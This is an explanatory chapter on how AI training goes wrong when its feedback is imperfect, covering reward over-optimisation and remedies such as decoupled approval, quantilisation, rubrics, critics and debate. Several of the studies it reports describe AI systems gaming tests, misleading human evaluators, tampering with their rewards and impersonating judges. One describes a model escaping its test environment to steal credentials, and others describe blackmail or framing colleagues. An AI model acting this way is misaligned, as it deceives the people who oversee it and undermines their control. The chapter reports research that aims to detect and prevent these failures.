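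## What happens when an agent optimises imperfect feedback

Training favours the outputs that score highest, including those that score too high by mistake. A feedback source that is wrong about one output in a hundred at the start of training can therefore end up wrong about nearly everything the agent produces.

### How selection magnifies a rare error

Suppose an agent writes n outputs and keeps the one with the best score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The source scores 99% of outputs correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worthless but get the top score of 1. The agent will pick one of these whenever it appears, and

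chance of at least one false top score = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Outputs compared | Chance of picking a worthless one | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.996 | 0.362 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.000 | 0.007 |

Comparing up to about ten outputs improves quality. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

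Some errors are less harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve. If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average. Harder selection improves quality by less than it raises the score, but never makes the result worse. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as in the table.

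### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure this effect in language models, Gao and colleagues needed more human judgements than they could afford to collect, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score while tracking the gold score.

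They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the outputs that the new policy produces. If every output it produces is twice as likely as before, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 outputs and 3.6 for 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

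gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly errors erode them. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 150 outputs, and choosing from more makes the result worse. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

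Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score a policy could reach. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

The gold model gave perfectly consistent labels, so the decline came entirely from the smaller models' failure to copy it. Human feedback also has a gap between what people approve of and what the designers want, which this experiment leaves out.

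Methods such as DPO have the same problem, even though they don't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

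The same pattern appears with newer kinds of feedback. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tested them on different questions. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score used as a reward rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, so a reader who judged by appearance might have thought the model had improved.

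Fresh feedback during training can reduce over-optimisation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that repeating RLHF in rounds reduces it, though each round helps less than the last. In the paper's own experiments, which add trusted checks to the reward during training, frequent checks reduce the reward a policy earns without real improvement.

### Learning to convince the evaluator

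A policy that exploits a reward model may produce outputs that people easily recognise as bad, but it is more worrying if the outputs also fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They trained models with three different rewards, then asked people to judge whether outputs were correct. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

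| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this question task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing the two simplest program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. When their answers were wrong, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read but more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so they were not being lazier.

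*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious flaws in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage. Training could therefore still reward persuasive answers but had little way to reward correct ones.

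When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the apparent exploitation disappeared. When they used the newer model but kept the original cuts to the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but didn't rerun that task.

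The original study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It does suggest that a model that learns persuasion from a reward model unable to check the facts can also persuade people who can check them, since the evaluators could read the passage. Wen and colleagues also report that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models' answers were wrong.

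The over-agreeable GPT-4o update is an example from a real product, and OpenAI has explained why its checks missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. None of the evaluations used to approve the launch tracked sycophancy.

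Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. The company called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to memory, that had each looked beneficial alone, so we can't tell from the explanation how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

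### When exploiting faulty tests affects other behaviour

Models often learn to exploit loopholes without being told to, as *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in four purpose-built environments. Several teams have asked whether a model that learns this also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt described ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so in nearly every answer by the end of training. They then tested the model in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system and another where it could falsely accuse a colleague to gain influence.

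Misalignment in these scenarios rose at about the time the model began to exploit the tests, but not in runs where the model never learned to exploit them. It was also lower in models trained on a version without the loopholes.

This result also depends on what the training prompt says about exploiting the tests. In some runs, the team added a sentence saying that it was acceptable. These models still learned to exploit the tests, but they were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that never did. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, while a model with permission learns only how to pass the tests.

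A model's stated attitude did not predict its behaviour. Jose and Stastny trained another model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploitation as compatible with good behaviour. This model spoke favourably of exploiting tests, yet after the same training it was more misaligned (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than models not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment with four open models. The models consistently learned to exploit tests when the prompt described how, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. The overall misalignment rate reached 12.8% in one of the worst runs, mainly because that model framed a colleague in 65% of trials. The largest model showed almost no increase in misalignment when it learned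 to exploit tests from hints in the prompt.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) report what they call preliminary evidence that models trained on examples of harmless exploitation also gave harmful advice and tried to evade shutdown. By contrast, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment after similar training. However, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active, which may be an early warning.

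In the most realistic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

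That model appeared aligned when it had no obvious grader and no way to score highly by misbehaving, so standard alignment tests could easily have missed the problem. The team found no evidence that the model sought to preserve itself or sabotage research. Because the team chose exploitable environments, the experiment shows what neglecting such loopholes could cause, not what normal training does.

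However, there are signs of related reasoning in ordinary training. In July 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what a grader wants, without special prompting. This reasoning alone doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Changing the feedback itself

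The model that Qi and colleagues trained would also tamper with its own reward function. Anthropic calls this reward tampering, and calls exploiting a source's errors specification gaming. An assistant that flatters a user may earn a sincere thumbs-up, whereas one that edits the stored rating gets a high score whatever the user thought.

An agent can also tamper with the source of its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, gives the example of an assistant that gradually makes its user easier to please. Better judgement alone can't solve these problems, because the agent can interfere with the judgement or with how it is recorded.

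The paper's solution, decoupled approval, works as follows:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy, one to take and one to ask about.
3. It takes the first action, which may alter the feedback system.
4. The supervisor rates the second action, and the agent receives this rating through the possibly altered system.
5. Training uses the rating to make the second action more or less likely in that situation.

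The rating must cover an action's long-term consequences, because the agent only tries to maximise immediate approval. The guarantee also requires tampering to affect all ratings equally:

observed approval = true approval + offset

The offset may depend on the situation that the agent's action led to, but not on which action the supervisor is rating. Some assumption like this is necessary because the corrupt-reward theorems rule out learning under arbitrary corruption.

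Suppose an agent can work, which deserves 1 point of approval, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the system records. At first it does each half the time. With ordinary feedback on the action taken, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, half of all ratings get the extra 10 points, whichever action they concern:

average rating for working = 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

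average rating for tampering = 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Working keeps its lead of 1 point, so the agent learns to work.

The method can fail if tampering raises only the ratings of tampering. In the example, working would then average 1 point and tampering 5. But if the agent initially tampered only 5% of the time, tampering would average 0.5 and working would still score higher. Uesato and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that the method may remain safe under weaker assumptions if tampering starts out rare.

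They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback, so it could change its score by moving them. The table shows results for agents trained with policy gradients, except for the two with ordinary rewards and the one with protected rewards, which used a form of Q-learning:

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
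|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using immediate approval, which gave the agent no reason to look for the blocks. The agent still tampered when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. In the Q-learning versions of the two approval methods, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%.

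The tampering detector caught every case when the team tested it on another agent. But the agent trained against it tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. As with faulty checkers, the detector's good performance did not last once the agent had an incentive to find the cases it missed.

The simulated supervisor was unusually good because its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards. A real supervisor would have to predict the results of actions that the agent hadn't taken. Decoupling also can't correct a supervisor's sincere mistakes, such as approving of flattery.

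### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimises. The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from a reference policy does this:

training goal = average observed reward − penalty weight × KL divergence

The policy that maximises this goal has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(observed reward / penalty weight)

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's outputs are worthless but score 1, and the rest are decent and correctly score 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy produces worthless outputs 2.7% of the time. This rises to 6.9% with a weight of 0.25 and to 60% with a weight of 0.1.

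The penalty relies on the reference policy rarely producing outputs that the source overrates. It also holds back real improvements. If the rare outputs in this example were excellent and deserved their score of 1, the penalty would keep them just as rare.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the reference, but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Golechha and colleagues tried two penalty weights as well as no penalty, and their models still learned to exploit tests in most cases. With the larger weight, the exploit was more often missing from the models' written reasoning, which could make it harder to notice.

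*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small example with five possible outputs to show why it matters which outputs the feedback source overrates. The reference policy had an average true reward of 0.31. When the source overrated two rare outputs, flexible optimisation raised the true reward to about 0.67, but stronger optimisation brought it down to 0.40. A more restricted method ended at 0.60. When the source instead overrated an output that was already common, the restricted method reached an observed reward of 0.87 but a true reward of only 0.04. Limiting how far the policy could move from the reference gave little protection, because it could reach the overrated output with a small change.

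Damage can also occur at a KL divergence that looks very small. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. These values may be per-token averages, in which case the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. Either way, a team couldn't have chosen a safe limit from the divergence alone.

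### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, the method that reduced worst-case regret under corrupt rewards, limits selection directly. The agent draws outputs from a reference policy, ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 10%, for example, it could write 100 outputs and choose one of the top ten at random. With enough samples,

chance of any output ≤ chance under the reference policy / q

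If 1% of the reference policy's outputs wrongly receive top scores, an agent that samples from the top-scoring 10% will choose one of them at most 10% of the time. In the example that opened this section, the average true quality of this agent's outputs is 0.86, compared with 0.36 for an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 outputs.

The same limit applies to harm. If the reference policy causes 1,000 points of damage once in 10,000 outputs, its expected damage is 0.1 points per output. Sampling from the top 10% can raise that to at most 1 point, even if every harmful output gets a perfect score. The agent doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful, but the designers need a reference policy whose expected damage would still be acceptable if it rose tenfold. A smaller q gives better outputs when the scores are right but weakens the protection against scoring errors.

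The drawback is that the agent passes over the highest-scoring option. If all the scores in the example were correct, sampling from the top 10% would give an average quality of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the best of 100. The loss is larger when one rare solution is far better than the rest, as in a search for a proof or a working drug.

The protection also weakens when an agent makes a series of decisions. An agent that samples from the top 10% of actions at each of five steps could make a particular harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Sampling from the top 10% of complete plans keeps the limit at ten times, but the agent then has to generate and score many full plans, and the feedback source has to judge each one as a whole.

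## Asking better questions and informing the source

Limiting how hard an agent optimises reduces the damage from wrong scores, but a team can also try to get better feedback. It can ask clearer questions, give the source written rules, or help the source judge work that it couldn't judge alone.

### Ratings or comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that ratings and comparisons of language models' answers often conflict, as prices and choices did in the gamble experiments. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. When the team converted the scores into comparisons, the two formats gave different results for 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

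Many of these conflicts may be mild. If two answers both score 6 but the annotator prefers one in a direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict. Annotators also saw the answers in conflicting pairs as closer in quality. But some conflicts came from a change in what people looked for. For example, they scored a denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in the direct comparison.

The format also affected which training method looked better. When people compared answers, a system trained on comparisons led the original model by 11.2 points, and one trained on ratings led it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A team that tests a system with the same format it used for training may therefore overestimate the improvement.

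In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the team equalised the numbers.

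Comparisons alone don't show whether the best painting is excellent or merely the least bad. The team therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on the five-point scale, and placed the rest by comparison.

However, comparisons can be the worse choice when the judge is a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a policy learned to exploit a judge faster when the judge compared two solutions to a math problem than when it assessed one solution at a time. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. A judge forced to compare must also pick a winner even if both solutions are wrong.

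### Ties and strength of preference

Raters can avoid inventing a preference if the form doesn't force them to pick a winner. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has four options: A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option covers two different situations. If both answers are bad, the team learns something about the outputs, but if the rater can't judge them, the team should ask someone else. With separate options, the team would know which one the rater meant.

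Such options can also tempt people to skip difficult items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, let raters choose "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to try to avoid it.

Ties contain information about how close two outputs are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate between two models on Chatbot Arena of 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when the models are closely matched. Discarding ties therefore exaggerates differences. Suppose 45 people prefer output A, 15 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A gets 75% of the votes and the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each output lowers these to 65% and 0.6.

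Even when one output is clearly better than another, the difference may matter very little. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe one model that fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, and another that gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method that uses only the order of outputs can always find the model the developer would prefer. This problem arises even with one person's preferences, whereas the Pell Grant example involved users with different interests.

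One proposed remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, though some advantage was likely because only the first model had trained on amounts.

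Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may not reflect what people would give up. The team also divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. This corrects for people who name large sums for everything, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses the time people take to answer as an indirect sign of how strong their preference is. Response time is easy to record, but it also depends on text length and reading speed, so the method compares strength only within groups of similar judgements.

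### Criteria and rubrics

Raters who are asked which answer is better must each decide how much accuracy, completeness and style should count. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) replaces this question with specific criteria. If the supplied documents contain the answer, responses are compared on four criteria in order: whether the model tried to answer, whether the documents support what it wrote, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. The first criterion on which the responses differ decides which is better. If the documents don't contain the answer, the only criterion is whether the model declined to give one.

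Each preference then has a recorded reason, but because the order is fixed, a small difference in support from the documents outweighs a large difference in completeness. The method also discards ties, after which 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons remained.

Rubrics can go further, with separate criteria for each question. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses rubrics to build preference data in four steps:

1. Annotators with legal training write a rubric from the reference answer, the task requirements and their knowledge of the law.
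2. A program scores answers to questions with checkable results, and a language model scores the rest against the rubric.
3. The team selects pairs with a clear but not trivial difference in score.
4. A human annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the team keeps it only if the annotator agrees with the automatic preference.

A rubric lets a reviewer dispute a particular criterion instead of a general impression. But keeping only the pairs on which the annotator and the scores agree can't catch an omission that the rubric's author, the scoring model and the annotator all share. It also discards the disagreements, some of which might have revealed a fault in the rubric.

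### When written rules conflict

Companies also write general rules for how their models should behave, often called model specifications or constitutions. Researchers from Anthropic, Thinking Machines and other organisations tested how well such rules settle difficult cases (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*). They had language models write requests that set two values from a list of more than 3,000 against each other. Twelve leading models answered, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The twelve models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the 300,000 requests.

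The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using a majority vote of three model judges. All five models failed the check in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly with each other. If very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable option. For instance, one rule requires the model to assume users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, both helping and refusing can break a rule.

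The judges also interpreted the same rules differently. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out established theories made the curriculum inaccurate.

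The team designed the requests to cause conflicts, so these figures don't measure how often rules fail in ordinary use. Some failures may also come from the models or the judges rather than the rules. But the examples show how two careful raters could follow the same document and give opposite labels. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators then have to settle the conflict themselves, which gives them considerable discretion over the rankings.

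Rules can also be too general to rank acceptable answers. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed every answer. If a specification allows both a bare refusal and a helpful one, it gives a rater no basis for choosing between them. Disagreements like these can show where the specification needs a definition or an example.

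### Model-written critiques

Clear rules don't help a rater who can't find the mistake. One remedy is to have a model point out possible faults before the rater decides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

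Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether critiques help weaker models judge stronger ones. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In one condition, a critic also examined the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. Judges were scored on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument used more compute without helping.

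Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations without a gain, the judges checked much less themselves once they had a critique to read. Five combinations are too few for a general rule, but a team can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

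People also tend to accept explanations without checking them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's answers and were associated with poorer detection of its errors. Passages from the source document did not increase reliance.

Jain and colleagues found a similar difference when people checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. A model rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model rater was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model rater 60.5%. Using human answers for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing people the search results and quotations that the model rater had found, without its verdict or reasoning, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. As people gained experience, this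 evidence stopped helping them, and help that included the model rater's opinion began to make them less accurate.

### Breaking a task into parts

Decomposition divides a difficult judgement into smaller questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split each item into subtasks, answer them and state its confidence. People answered the subtasks on which the model had low confidence and could correct the rest. The model then combined everything into a final answer. On items where the model had low confidence, this method raised human accuracy by 25 points for questions about long texts and by 10 for fact-finding. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception, probably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

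A larger experiment reveals a more serious problem. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. The table compares majority answers with and without a version of this method. The figures in the last row follow from the others:

| Questions | People alone | People with decomposition |
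|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% right | 64.5% right |
| Those the model got wrong | 36.2% right | 21.8% right |
| Those the model got right | about 78% right | about 89% right |

People became more accurate overall but corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. The share of all questions on which they were right and the model was wrong fell from 13% to 8%. A team that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this drop and called the method a success. The method had turned people mostly into reviewers of the model's work, and on one set of questions the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. The team didn't design the comparison to establish cause, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change.

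Some judgements remain difficult even after they are broken into parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that too. Decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

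Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific topics. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, whether true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

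The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to 92 people, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than guessing. Combining several people's answers and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that model judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19 and other disputed subjects, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

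Debate can also reward rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study used only debates in which the tactics had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, although training selects for whatever persuades the judge.

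Kenton and colleagues tested this directly at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model played both roles, sometimes solving a problem and sometimes criticising a solution. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The table shows peak accuracy on new problems:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
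|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Stored correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic helped more later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy declined after its peak as the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

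This worked only after the team limited the length of critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, critics invented quotations when the judge was weaker still. Mathematics has definite answers, so the result may not carry over to questions of value or taste.

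### Choosing what to ask and whom

No team can afford expert help with every question. Active learning means choosing the questions that should teach the learner most for their cost. For a comparison with a right answer, the expected information in one reply is

expected information = H(q) − H(c)

where q is the predicted probability that the source will answer "A", c is the probability that the source is right, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit.

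Suppose the learner has no idea which output is better. A reply from an expert who is right 90% of the time gives it 0.53 bits of information, and a reply from a cheaper rater who is right 70% of the time gives it 0.12 bits. The expert therefore provides more information for the money at up to about 4.5 times the rater's price. If the learner is already 95% sure which output is better, even the expert's reply gives it only 0.12 bits.

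This favours questions the learner is most uncertain about, but some of these have no right answer. If people are evenly split between two outputs, the learner's prediction will stay near 50% however many people it asks. It should then stop asking, which requires distinguishing its own ignorance from people's real indifference or disagreement.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies which teacher to ask. If teachers are Boltzmann-rational, as the paper assumes, the most accurate one isn't always the most informative. Suppose output A is better than B by either 1 point or 3. A nearly perfect teacher picks A almost every time in both cases, so its answers reveal little about the size of the gap. A noisier teacher picks A 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so repeated answers can tell the two cases apart.

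*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (Freedman et al., 2023) adds a price for each teacher and estimates the teachers' rationality instead of assuming that the learner knows it. In this problem, called a "hidden utility bandit", the agent can't see how valuable its outcomes are, so it has to decide when a teacher is worth paying for.

Rationality in these models describes how noisy a teacher's choices are, not whether they are systematically wrong. A teacher who always prefers the longer answer chooses very predictably, so the learner could mistake that teacher for a highly rational one who values length.

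### Cheap labels or reference labels

For example, a team might have $500 to label 100 pairs of medical answers, 20 of which concern drug doses. A cheap label costs $1 and is right 80% of the time on the other 80 pairs, but only 20% of the time on the dose pairs, because the raters share a misconception. A specialist's reference label costs $10 and is always right.

One plan is to buy five cheap labels for each pair and take the majority. Another is to buy one cheap label for each pair, then replace 40 of those labels, chosen at random, with reference labels.

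In a third plan, the team first checks the cheap labels by buying both kinds of label for five dose pairs and five other pairs. On average, the cheap label will be wrong on four of the dose pairs and one of the others. The team then buys reference labels for the other 15 dose pairs and three cheap labels for each of the remaining 75 pairs.

| Plan | Cost | Expected correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap labels for each pair | $500 | 76.5 |
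| One cheap label for each pair, 40 random reference labels | $500 | 80.8 |
| Check, then specialists for doses and cheap labels elsewhere | $485 | 92.2 |

Even with unlimited cheap labels, the first plan would get at most 80 pairs right, because the majority would be wrong about every dose. If the cheap raters had no misconception and were right 80% of the time on everything, the first plan would produce 94.2 correct labels and the third 92.2. Using specialists for doses therefore loses about two correct labels if the suspected misconception doesn't exist and gains about 16 if it does.

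The third plan depends on someone suspecting that doses are a problem. Ten pairs chosen at random would include only two about doses on average, and two wrong labels could easily look like ordinary noise. The plan also fails if the specialists share the raters' misconception.
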